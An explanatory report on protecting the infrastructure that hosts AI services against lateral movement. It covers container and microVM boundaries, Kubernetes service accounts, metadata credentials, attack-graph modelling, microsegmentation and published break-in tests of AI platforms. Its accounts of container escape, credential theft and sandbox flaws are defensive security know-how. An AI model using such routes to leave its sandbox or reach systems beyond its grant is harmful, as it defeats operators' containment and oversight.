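# Hardening the Hosting Environment of AI Systems Against Lateral Movement

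## What an AI service runs on, and how an intruder moves beyond it

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from the first system they compromise to others on the same network or in the same cloud account. The first system, where the intruder can run code or issue commands, is called the foothold. The blast radius is all the systems and data the intruder can reach from there. Hardening a hosting environment against lateral movement means setting up the machines, networks and accounts around a program to keep the blast radius small. The problem is much older than AI services. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) lists lateral movement among the most common techniques attackers use once inside an organisation's network.

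AI adds a good deal of new software that intruders can use to get in. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the software that has grown up around deployed language models as young, fast-changing and run outside hardened production environments. It calls the risks "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". For example, an inference server (software that loads a trained model and answers requests with it) may have no password, or a configuration file full of keys may sit where anyone can download it.

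### Machines, containers and clusters

Every service ultimately runs on a physical server. A company may own the server and keep it in its own building ("on premises"), or rent part of one from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The rented part is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The core of an operating system is the kernel, which controls memory, disks and devices for every program.

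A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages a program with the files it needs and runs it apart from other programs. But all the containers on a machine share that machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel endangers all of them. A microVM is a small virtual machine that gives a workload its own kernel but is lighter than a full virtual machine.

Organisations with many containers tend to manage them with Kubernetes, an open-source system that *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) calls the de facto standard. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as a group of one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. A node is a machine that runs pods. A cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, is a set of nodes plus a control plane, which manages them. More loosely, "control plane" means any interface through which people administer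 a cluster or cloud account, such as by creating machines, changing permissions or deleting storage. An intruder who takes over a control plane has little need to break into the systems it manages.

Kubernetes also runs on a company's own hardware, where a node is a server in a rack. In a company that doesn't use Kubernetes, a pod roughly corresponds to several programs on one machine. The control plane roughly corresponds to the company directory, which is the central record of accounts and their rights, together with the console that manages virtual machines.

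A workload identity is the account a program uses to authenticate to other services. Kubernetes calls these accounts "service accounts". By default, according to Red Hat's guide to lateral movement, it mounts one in every pod so that the containers there can send requests to the control plane. Cloud providers attach a similar identity to a whole machine. A program on the machine gets temporary credentials for that identity from the metadata service, which it reaches at an internal address. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS replaces these credentials automatically and makes the new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

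Short-lived credentials from a cloud metadata service are safer than a permanent password in a file, because a stolen credential soon expires. But an intruder who can run code on the machine can usually request credentials from the same service, and can keep getting fresh ones while they still have access. On-premises systems have no close counterpart to the metadata service. Their nearest equivalent to a workload identity is a service account in the company directory, often with a password or key file stored on the server itself.

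### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much parental leave the company offers. In a reference design from Google Cloud, the application first converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then searches a vector database, which stores embeddings of passages from the company's documents, and retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question. It combines the passages and the question into one prompt and sends that to the inference server, which runs on a node with graphics processors (GPUs). The answer returns to the application, goes through a safety filter and reaches the employee.

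Many deployments also include an AI gateway, a service between applications and model providers that routes requests and usually holds the providers' keys, so that each team doesn't need its own account with every provider. If the model can use tools to run code it has written, for instance to do a calculation, the deployment also needs a sandbox, an environment that limits what that code can access.

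Each part has a fairly short list of connections that it needs in order to do its job:

| Part | Needs to connect to | Secrets it typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gateway or inference server, vector database, login service | Database password, a key for the gateway |
| AI gateway | Model providers, inference servers, its own database | Providers' keys, a master key, keys issued to teams, database login |
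| Inference server | Storage that holds the model; other nodes, if the model spans several | Storage credentials; users' prompts in memory |
| Vector database | Nothing outward, as a rule | Material from internal documents |
| Tool sandbox | Whatever the tool requires, sometimes nothing | Preferably none |
| GPU node | Control plane, store of container images | Its own cloud identity, and the secrets of every pod on it |

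In an August report on three break-ins at AI workloads, Microsoft (2026) advises operators to treat gateways as secrets stores of the most sensitive class. An inference server should be less sensitive, but it often holds credentials it doesn't need to answer users' questions. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) lists three sets of such credentials that an intruder can get from one compromised inference pod in Microsoft's cloud: tokens for other services in the cluster, logins for the systems that build and store software and models, and access to the cloud control plane through the pod's managed identity.

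### The parts that work offstage

In Google Cloud's design, uploading a document triggers a data-processing worker that fetches the file, splits it into chunks, computes the embeddings and writes them to the vector database. This worker is a security concern because it opens files that may come from outside the company while it has permission to read storage and write to a database.

Such workers often run on Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines. Ray's *Security* explains that the developers built Ray for a safe network and trusted code, and it tells operators to enforce isolation outside Ray. Ray can run many jobs in one cluster but does not isolate them from each other, so teams that need separation need separate clusters. Since version 2.52.0, operators can require a token for access, which the developers say should supplement network isolation, not replace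 it.

A workflow server runs sequences of tasks, such as fetching the previous night's data, retraining a model and sending a report. Because it is built to run commands, anyone who can define a workflow can run code, and the server usually has access to the credentials for all the systems its tasks touch. A package mirror is an internal service that lets machines install software libraries without using the public internet. Chatbot users see neither of them, and an inventory of "the AI system" can easily leave them out.

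### Four routes onward

An intruder with a foothold can follow open network paths, use credentials they obtain, escape from the container to its host, or go through a service that many workloads share.

Open network paths are the simplest of these. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod accepts all inbound connections until someone writes a policy to isolate it. Much AI software relies on such a policy. vLLM, an inference server, can spread one large model over several machines, and vLLM's *Security* warns that all traffic between those machines is insecure by default. The underlying library accepts connections from anywhere without checks and sends messages unencrypted. Its developers left out authorisation to improve performance. That choice is defensible on a private network with nothing else on it, but on a flat company network, an intruder on an unrelated machine can connect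 without a password.

An intruder with valid credentials can move to another system without exploiting a flaw in it. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions in Kubernetes, describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a third-party management program whose service account can grant roles. The attacker uses that permission to become cluster administrator and can then read the cluster's secrets. Only the initial takeover exploits a bug, because the permissions allow every later step. Microsoft (2026), in a May analysis of a cloud-wide breach, observes that attackers increasingly target identities and the control plane instead of individual devices, since they can then move laterally through legitimate administrative features and leave fewer traces.

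An intruder can escape from a container to the host through a flaw in the shared kernel, but often the operator's own configuration already gives the container access to the host. A "privileged" container has nearly the powers of the host itself, and other containers have host directories or control channels mounted inside them. In one of the break-ins that Microsoft investigated, a workflow server had access to the socket that controls Docker, the program running the containers on that machine. The intruders used it to read the environment settings of neighbouring containers, which often contain passwords and keys. GPUs may increase the risk. Sharma and Sedai report that GPU nodes in the clusters they observed run privileged out of "architectural necessity", so whoever compromises a container frequently has the node as well. They give no count, and it is hard to tell from their account how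 general the pattern is.

Shared services connect workloads that the network otherwise keeps apart. OpenAI disables internet access for some of the sandboxes in which its models run code. For a time, it gave the models access to Artifactory, a package manager it hosts internally, so that they could install certain software packages. The arrangement is reasonable, but it leaves each sandbox connected to a shared service, and a flaw in that service weakens the isolation of every sandbox that uses it.

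Real intrusions combine these routes, so a barrier on one protects less if another is open. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an intruder at the company, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, got from a data-processing worker to its node, collected cloud and cluster credentials there and moved into several internal clusters.

### Keeping intruders out, and keeping them in one place

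Preventing the first break-in is a separate job from limiting what an intruder can do afterward. Patching the inference server, requiring a login and keeping the server off the public internet are all preventive measures. Measures that limit an intruder still help once an attacker can run commands inside the inference server. For example, a rule that blocks the server's pod from reaching the metadata service still restricts the attacker at that point, when the patch that would have kept them out no longer helps.

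Defences against entry and against onward movement overlap. A patched gateway resists attacks from a neighbouring pod as well as from the internet, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Network security fundamentals*, says a network's architecture should both make compromise more difficult and reduce its impact. With AI software, both defences can also fail together. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, reports that serving frameworks often ship with settings meant for a trusted network and leave isolation to the operator. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, accepts only local connections by default, but the documented set-up for several users opens it to the whole network. If the operator never adds isolation, nothing blocks an intruder's entry or onward movement.

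Containment draws on three older ideas from general computer security: least privilege, default-deny egress and admission control. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. For the chatbot, this would mean an inference server whose identity can read one folder of model files and do nothing else. However, permissions tend to pile up. Sharma and Sedai cite a finding that 51% of workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. An intruder could use these accounts, and removing them would not affect any program. Default-deny egress applies least privilege to outgoing traffic by blocking all connections except those on an approved list. NCSC prefers such allow lists to deny lists because a deny list can stop only what its author already knew about. Admission control applies the same idea to containers through rules that a cluster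 checks before it lets a pod start. One such rule refuses privileged containers, which closes an easy way to the host.

Network segmentation divides a network so that each system can reach only the systems it needs to. Traditionally, firewalls separate a few large zones, and all the systems within a zone can reach one another. Microsegmentation puts boundaries around single workloads or small groups of them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends it for cloud, on-premises and mixed environments. It also recommends that the rules use other information about each connection in addition to network addresses.

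Zero trust goes further and treats no part of the network as safe, so a request is never trusted just because of where on the network it comes from. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the standard US government description, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain that under the older model, nothing hinders attackers' lateral movement once they are past the perimeter. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already present and checks the identity and authorisation behind each request for access. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of the two models.

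None of these ideas works well against an intruder who uses a compromised program exactly as its operator set it up. A gateway has to reach its own database, so segmentation must leave that path open. In another of the cases Microsoft describes, the intruders read the gateway's database with the gateway's own login. Zero trust similarly struggles with a request that carries a valid identity. Sharma and Sedai note that a pod's call to the metadata service for credentials looks the same whether the pod's own software or an attacker makes it. The operator can still limit what that login or identity can do, so least privilege probably matters more here than the other two.

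The evidence on how well hardening works comes in several kinds of unequal strength. Some researchers model a network and compute what an intruder could reach, so their results are only as good as their description of the network. Others attack real containers and virtual machines, which shows that a boundary can fail but not how often it does. Operators publish designs that prove a measure is practical, but the operators have a stake in it. Case reports from victims and investigators record what attackers did, but only in break-ins that someone noticed and chose to report. Field measurements count weaknesses across many systems. Bufalino and colleagues, for example, found 634 network misconfigurations in 287 open-source applications for Kubernetes, which shows how common the openings are but not how many of them intruders have used. Official guidance and surveys of experts draw on a great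 deal of experience but do not always show the data behind it. Controlled experiments, in which attackers face the same network with and without a barrier, come closest to measuring the barrier's effect, though a test network is usually smaller and tidier than a real one.

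## Modelling which systems an intruder can reach

An attack graph is a map of a network in which each point is a system. An arrow from one system to another means that whoever controls the first can take control of the second, for example because the first holds an administrator's password for the second. The blast radius is every system that can be reached from the foothold by following any number of arrows.

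*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) dates the academic literature on such graphs from Phillips and Swiler's 1998 work. The points in these graphs don't always stand for systems. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), each point is a single action by the intruder, and a path from the top of the graph to the bottom is a complete attack. A graph of systems has less detail, but it is enough to show why hardening one machine at a time can achieve less than expected.

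### A worked example

Suppose an intruder can run code on the inference server behind a company's chatbot, and the operator has made some common mistakes configuring the systems around it. The build system, which turns source code into the software the company runs, is in the same cloud account as the server.

| Control of | Gives control of | Reason in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Gateway, vector database, document store | The server holds a powerful login for each |
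| Inference server | Host node | The server's container is privileged |
| Host node | Other pods, cluster control plane | The host runs the pods and stores a cluster administrator's credential |
| Control plane | Host node, cloud administrator account | It manages the host, and the cluster's own cloud identity has administrator rights |
| Gateway | Cloud administrator account | The gateway's cloud key has administrator rights |
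| Cloud administrator account | Control plane, build system | The account administers both |

The intruder can reach all eight other systems, and none is more than three steps away.

Making the container unprivileged removes the arrow from the server to its host, but the intruder can still go through the gateway to the cloud account, then to the control plane, and from there to the host and its pods. The blast radius is still eight. If the operator instead removes the administrator rights from the gateway's key, the blast radius is also eight, because the intruder can go through the host and the control plane to the cloud account, and then to the build system. If the operator makes both changes, the intruder can reach only the gateway, the vector database and the document store.

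The two routes run in parallel, so the blast radius shrinks only when both are closed. An operator who tried each fix separately would see no improvement from either and might drop both.

A minimum cut is the smallest set of arrows whose removal separates the foothold from a chosen target. If some arrows are harder to remove than others, each is weighted by difficulty, and the minimum cut is the set with the lowest total weight. For the cloud account, the minimum cut is two arrows, because two routes that share no arrow lead there. For the build system, it is the single arrow from the cloud account.

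Minimum cuts of the same size can leave different blast radii. Removing the gateway's route to the cloud account and the host's route to the control plane also protects the cloud account but leaves five systems within reach. Removing the gateway's and the control plane's routes to the cloud account leaves six. In this example, cutting closer to the foothold protects more systems.

The minimum cut may also stop the service from working. *Three-Terminal Reachability-Preserving Minimum Node Cut* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which the cut must make the target unreachable while keeping two protected points connected. These points could be an application and the system that monitors it. This version is harder to solve than an ordinary minimum cut, and the paper offers an algorithm that finds approximate answers.

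Some arrows are built into the product, and no setting removes them. In ordinary Kubernetes, for example, the control plane commands the nodes. *C8s* (2026) proposes a Kubernetes design in which hardware encrypts each pod's memory. The paper claims that an intruder who held the control plane could stop pods or refuse to start them, but could not read their data. In the chatbot example, the operator would still have to take the administrator rights away from the cluster's cloud identity, because the arrow those rights create doesn't depend on reading any pod's memory.

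### Layers that fail together

The example treats each arrow as either present or absent. Many real barriers occasionally fail, so people also reason about them with probabilities.

Suppose an intruder has to get past a container boundary, then a network rule, then a login on the target, and each barrier fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

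Now suppose that one administrator account manages all three barriers, and that the intruder steals it with probability 0.05. If the intruder steals the account, all three barriers fail at once; otherwise they fail independently, as before. The total probability that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, roughly fifty times as high as before. A fourth barrier under the same account would barely help, since the total can't fall below 0.05. Halving the chance that the intruder steals the account would reduce the total to about 0.026.

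Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general rule for two defences A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two defences are weak against the same attacks. If two kinds of attack are equally common, and A misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second, its average failure rate is 10%. If B has the same weakness, 2% of all attacks get past both, twice the 1% that independence would give. If B instead misses 20% of the second kind and none of the first, its average is still 10%, but no attack gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend choosing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others.

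There is good evidence against assuming independence, though it comes from accidental faults. Engineers have long had separate teams write the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the assumption of independent failures has turned out "not to be tenable". In some experiments the covariance between two versions' failures was far larger than the product of their failure rates. Using the versions together still improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent.

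Intruders probably make matters worse, because they can deliberately look for the shared weakness. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the thirteen root servers of the internet's naming system. Guessing a different password for each server takes an attacker about thirteen times as much work as breaking into one, but an attacker who finds a flaw that opens a back door in all of them does hardly any more work than for one.

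AI hosting has many shared causes. The containers on a GPU node share a kernel, and several sandboxes may use one package service, as OpenAI's did. The same few administrators often manage the cluster, the firewall and the cloud account. On an attack graph, a shared administrator is a point with arrows to all the systems meant to back each other up. An analyst who counts barriers but omits that point will get a figure closer to 0.001 than to 0.051.

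### Chains of stolen logins

Real networks have too many arrows to inspect by eye. When someone logs in to a machine on a Windows company network, the machine keeps a ticket that lets it act on that person's behalf. An intruder on the machine can use the ticket to take over other machines that the person administers, and may find more people's tickets there. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

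An attack graph of one large organisation, built from eight and a half days of records in March 2007, had 351,919 points, which were machines, accounts and groups of accounts. Its 4.5 million arrows represented logins, group memberships and administrative rights. In a sample of 1,000 machines on which someone had logged in, an intruder starting from any of 981 could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

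That count assumes people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder can wait for them. Dunagan and colleagues also tried the assumption most favourable to the defender, in which tickets disappear immediately and no login happens again. From the median starting machine, the intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day.

The Heat-ray program suggests which arrows to remove from the graph. A minimum cut protects a chosen target, but a large organisation also needs to protect thousands of ordinary desktops. Heat-ray therefore looks for a sparsest cut, a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and a learning algorithm uses the answers to estimate which other changes would be practical.

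Over ten rounds, Heat-ray made 9,000 suggestions. The researchers accepted 1,745, using guidelines they wrote after working with the organisation's administrators. The number of sampled machines from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after the first round and to 41 after the tenth. The work took less than three hours, excluding the time needed to make the changes on real machines.

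Dunagan and colleagues compared this with two simple rules. Removing administrative rights from the groups with the widest reach left 503 of the 1,000 machines as dangerous starting points. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776. Applying both rules left 240, because, as in the chatbot example, each rule closed routes that the other left open.

All these results come from deleting arrows in the graph, and nobody attacked the network before and after to test them. The graph is still fairly reliable, because its arrows are based on recorded logins and actual administrative rights, which give control by design. The same kind of graph applies quite directly to AI clusters, since a GPU node that holds the tokens of every pod on it is much like a desktop where several administrators have logged in.

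Companies have standard tools for drawing these graphs, but the problem persists. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on Microsoft's company directory, cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to the most critical tier of systems. One cause is drift, as when an administrator signs in to an ordinary computer and creates an arrow from that computer to everything the administrator controls. The next person to check the configuration may see nothing wrong.

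Ngo also criticises earlier models for recommending that operators remove permissions people need for their work. In one of the thesis's own models, the administrator is asked to decide on risky paths, and the goal is to cut off the critical tier with as few questions as possible. Ngo shows that finding the best order of questions is computationally intractable, so the software has to approximate it on large networks.

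### Microsegmentation on a graph

Heat-ray removes logins and rights, whereas microsegmentation removes network connections. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) used graphs to estimate how much microsegmentation helps. Using data from a university and a life-care organisation, it compared each network when flat with the same network under microsegmentation rules. An arrow in its connection graph means only that the rules allow one host to connect to another.

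| | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs of hosts linked by any chain | 5.6% | 27.3% |

As the last two rows show, segmentation removed almost all the direct connections, but at the university nearly every host could still reach nearly every other through intermediate hosts. Basta and colleagues trace this to management services, such as the company directory and backups, which have to connect to a great many machines and were more numerous at the university. On the flat network every host was one step from every other, while on the segmented networks the average was a little over two steps and the maximum was three.

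The last row is a pessimistic reading, because permission to connect to a system does not give an intruder control of it. An intruder would have to break into the directory server before going through it, and that may be hard. The benefit of microsegmentation in these two networks therefore depends largely on how well the organisations defended a few shared servers.

The comparison also favours microsegmentation because Basta and colleagues assumed that every host on the flat network could connect to every other, while real networks often have some restrictions already. One co-author works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

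The university data also included the results of a vulnerability scan. The researchers fed these and the firewall rules into MulVAL, an open-source program that works out attack paths from logical rules. The number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, but the very shortest still took only two steps. The average risk score improved by just 20%, because the unpatched flaws remained. An intruder needs only one path that works, so the 20% is probably nearer to the practical benefit than the 99.7% fall in the number of paths.

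### Missing arrows and guessed probabilities

Researchers have since used MulVAL on AI systems. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) applies it to the systems around deployed models, and *ATAG* (2025) to applications built on AI agents. The reliability of the results depends on how well MulVAL predicts what attackers can do.

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested this against human attackers. They gave two teams two days to break into the networks of eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in all. The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise, and were more than three times as likely to take over one of these as one it had marked as possible to compromise. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame errors in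 the vulnerability scanner's output and the way MulVAL interpreted it. Basta and colleagues used a different scanner, but their attack-path figures depend on the same kind of input.

Their connection counts and Heat-ray's results don't depend on a scanner, because an operator can look up permissions and firewall rules. Software flaws are harder to identify, since a scanner can report only flaws that someone has already described. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection* adds that cloud scanning tools also need a rule for each newly disclosed flaw, and that there is a delay before the rule is available. Existing checkers also could not detect many of the Kubernetes misconfigurations that Bufalino and colleagues counted.

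In the chatbot example, a graph built from scans would have no arrow from an unprivileged container to its host, even if an undiscovered kernel flaw allowed an escape. An operator can add that arrow by hand to see what an intruder could reach after escaping the container, without estimating how likely the flaw is.

Other models do put a probability on every arrow. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) assigns each network service a "pivot potential", the chance that an intruder who can connect to it will take over the machine behind it. Remote login services get high values and database ports low ones. If a machine offers two services with values of 0.5 and 0.2, the intruder fails at both with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.6. The model repeats this calculation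 step by step across the network. Averaging the results over all starting points gives the share of machines an intruder can expect to compromise.

Tyagi and Murugesan, who work for the segmentation company ColorTokens, report that removing the services with high values reduces the blast radius the most. This result is close to the assumptions they put into the model, so the ranking would be more convincing if the values came from observed intrusions.

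Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge another weakness in the model, which treats different routes as independent. Two independent routes that each work with probability 0.5 give the intruder a 0.75 chance overall, but if both depend on the same stolen password, the chance is only 0.5. Assuming independence therefore makes the network look more dangerous than it is. When the intruder must get past several barriers in a row, the same assumption makes the network look safer than it is. For linked routes, Tyagi and Murugesan suggest using the probability of the most likely route as a lower bound.

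### Cloud permissions

In a cloud account, many of the arrows are permissions. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tests AI systems on cloud security investigations, with questions such as which secrets a compromised workload exposes and which resources someone can reach from another account. An analyst can't answer these directly from a list of permissions, because a harmless-looking permission may let its holder take on a second role with wider rights.

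*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) looks for such chains in a simulated AWS organisation with 250 users and 45 roles. In its example, a developer who should see only development data can reach production data because one role inherits rights from another by mistake. A vulnerability scan would not find this path because it involves no software flaw.

Some measures of blast radius leave these chains out. *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (2025) describes a score for service accounts in Microsoft's cloud, based on how widely an account's permissions spread across the organisation's resources. The score runs from 0, for no permissions, to 1, for permissions over the whole organisation. It helps find oversized accounts, but an intruder could still use an account with a low score to reach one with a high score.

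*Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) contrasts two Kubernetes tools that use different sources for the graph's arrows. KubeHound uses saved configuration files, while the paper's own tool, KuTIE, uses counts of live requests between services. Live traffic shows which connections the service uses, and so which ones an operator can't remove without breaking something. However, it is a poor guide to the blast radius, because an intruder can take a permitted route that no program has ever used.

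These graphs start to go out of date as soon as they are drawn. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked the permissions of workload identities in one organisation's Azure environment for about a year, using around 100 snapshots. About 11,000 identities had permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared later. An inventory taken on the first day would have missed nearly two-thirds of all the identities seen during the study.

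The set of permission profiles was much more stable. Parisel found that, of the new identities that had been present long enough to judge, 99.2% ended up with a set of permissions that the original identities also had. Most had it from the first snapshot in which they appeared. Operators who map what each kind of identity can reach may therefore not need to redo the whole graph every week, as long as they promptly match new identities to a kind.

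An identity's permissions can also rise and fall over time. Parisel describes an identity that can only read data today but has repeatedly held full ownership rights. An audit conducted while it is read-only would rate it as low-risk. In the largest group of related profiles, 132 identities went through recurring cycles in which at least one change of permissions had no direct way back. Parisel argues that operators should rate such an identity by the highest rights in its cycle. The data come from a single organisation, and Parisel did not test whether any of these cycles had played a part in a real intrusion.

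## Security researchers' tests of containers, virtual machines and shared GPUs

An attack graph usually has no arrow from a well-configured container to its host, because the analyst assumes that code inside the container can't escape. Security researchers test that assumption by running their own code inside a container or virtual machine and trying to break out. Their results matter particularly for AI hosts, which run untrusted code far more often than ordinary web servers do.

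### Why AI hosts run untrusted code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, but a file in pickle, a common Python format for storing models, can also include code that the computer runs while loading the file. In a test published in 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, added code to a copy of a well-known language model and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The platform ran the code when it loaded the file.

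Hugging Face scans uploads and labels the pickle files it considers dangerous, but at the time of the test it still ran them. Hugging Face told Wiz that it had considered banning the format but had chosen a "middle ground" because much of the AI community still uses it. It encourages people to switch to safetensors, a format that can't contain a program. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company JFrog flagged around 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, about a fifth of which could give an outsider remote control of the user's machine. Some may have been other researchers' experiments.

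Untrusted code also arrives in other ways. Replicate, which runs AI models for customers, accepts whole containers from them. SAP AI Core, a business service for training and running models, accepts descriptions of jobs and starts a pod for each. Some datasets come with their own loading program. AI agents write programs and run them, often before anyone has read them.

On most systems, an attacker has to find a flaw before they can run code. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the textbook *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, points out that an AI platform lets every customer run code, because running customers' models is the product. An attacker therefore starts with a foothold, and security depends on the boundary around it.

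### What each boundary leaves shared

The boundaries below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Boundary | What the code still shares | What an intruder gains if they get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | The host's kernel, including any GPU driver | The host and every container on it |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The host's kernel, through far fewer kinds of request | The same |
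| MicroVM | The parts of the host that run virtual machines and carry their traffic | The host and every microVM on it |
| Dedicated node | The network and the cluster's control plane | Whatever the node's identity and network position allow |
| Dedicated cloud account | The provider's own systems, and any service the operator connects | Whatever other accounts trust this one to do |

Hardening a container means removing permissions it doesn't need. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications*, a Kubernetes container by default runs as root (the administrator account), can write to its own file system, holds some risky kernel privileges and receives a service account token. The guide recommends changing all four defaults. An intruder in the hardened container can't easily install tools or change its configuration, and has no token for accessing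 the control plane.

Operators can also filter system calls. A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. The filter blocks calls that the program does not need, so an attacker who takes over the program cannot use them to exploit flaws in the kernel code that handles them.

The remaining calls still go to the kernel that all containers on the machine share, and kernel flaws stay useful to attackers for a long time. According to *容器逃逸* ("Container escape"), a news listing from Taiwan's iThome, CISA warned in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw made public four years earlier.

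A user-space kernel such as gVisor is an ordinary program that acts as the kernel for a container. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. To reach the host, an intruder would generally need to exploit one flaw in gVisor and another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

A microVM has its own kernel, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the microVM. *Firecracker*, the paper that introduced Amazon's widely used microVM software, explains that its developers wanted stronger security than containers offer, without the overhead of full virtual machines. They also wanted a smaller program between the virtual machine and the host. QEMU, the usual software for running virtual machines on Linux, had over 1.4 million lines of code at the time, any of which could contain a flaw.

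The ranking is approximate because products of the same type can differ a good deal. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on six measures, including how much of the host each product exposes, its past flaws and how fast its developers release patches. The paper concluded that no single measure is enough for a comparison.

An intruder who escapes to the host on a dedicated node finds no neighbouring workloads but still gets the node's identity, so the node needs narrow permissions too. A dedicated account also separates permissions, but only if the code inside it runs under an identity with few permissions. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, runs customers' training jobs in separate projects that Google owns. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied these projects because they connect Google's infrastructure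 to customers' resources. According to the textbook chapter, a training job there ran under an identity that could read and write storage far beyond what the job needed. For a similar problem with AI agents on the same service, Google advises customers to replace the default identity with one that they control and that has fewer permissions.

### Admission control, sockets and host directories

Admission control holds every pod to the same rules, which keeps one operator from deploying a pod with none of the settings a colleague used to harden another. Kubernetes has built-in sets of rules, and Alibaba Cloud recommends the one named "restricted". Operators who want their own rules can add a program such as Gatekeeper, which can refuse privileged containers, containers with a writable file system and containers that mount host directories.

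Mounts need their own rule because they can cancel all the other settings. A container runtime such as Docker accepts commands through a socket, which operators sometimes mount inside a container that needs to start others, such as a build tool or the workflow server in Microsoft's case. Anyone who controls that container can then make the runtime start another one with any privileges they choose. This works even if the first container is unprivileged and read-only, because the runtime acts with the host's privileges.

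Mounting a read-only folder of model files from the host is fairly harmless, but mounting a system directory is more dangerous because it may hold other pods' tokens or files that the host will later run.

Software that creates sandboxes for AI agents needs similar checks. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed two flaws in its OpenShell sandbox software, each rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), one let code escape from the sandbox, and the other meant that the interface for creating sandboxes did not properly block forbidden inputs.

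### Tests of three AI platforms

In 2024 Wiz published its tests of Hugging Face, Replicate (*The risk in malicious AI models*) and SAP AI Core (*SAPwned*). In each test, the researchers started as ordinary customers running code that the platform allowed.

| Target | Boundary that failed | Reach gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, running models | Between a pod and its node's cloud identity | Secrets in the cluster | Wiz advised blocking pods from the metadata service; Hugging Face reports that it resolved all the issues |
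| Hugging Face, building apps | Between customers in a shared store of container images | Other customers' images, to read or overwrite | Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal stores |
| Replicate | Between two containers in one pod | Other customers' prompts, and the power to alter the answers | Replicate removed two network privileges, then encrypted traffic from model pods |
| SAP AI Core | Admission rules, then internal services without logins | Control of the cluster, and customers' cloud credentials | SAP finished its fixes in May 2024, after Wiz got round the first one |

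None of these tests needed a flaw in the kernel. At Hugging Face, the pod could get the node's credentials from the metadata service. Wiz describes this access as a common insecure default in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The boundary was stronger in Hugging Face's service for hosting customers' apps, where the researchers found the environment around a running app "quite restrictive and isolated". But the platform also ran customers' code while building the app, in a separate environment that the operator had not hardened and that was connected to the shared image store.

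Replicate ran the model in an unprivileged pod with no service account, so the researchers could not easily reach the node or the control plane. However, the model's container shared the pod's network connection with a trusted container that passed customers' requests to it. The trusted container's traffic was unencrypted, and the model's container had enough network privileges to read and interfere with that traffic.

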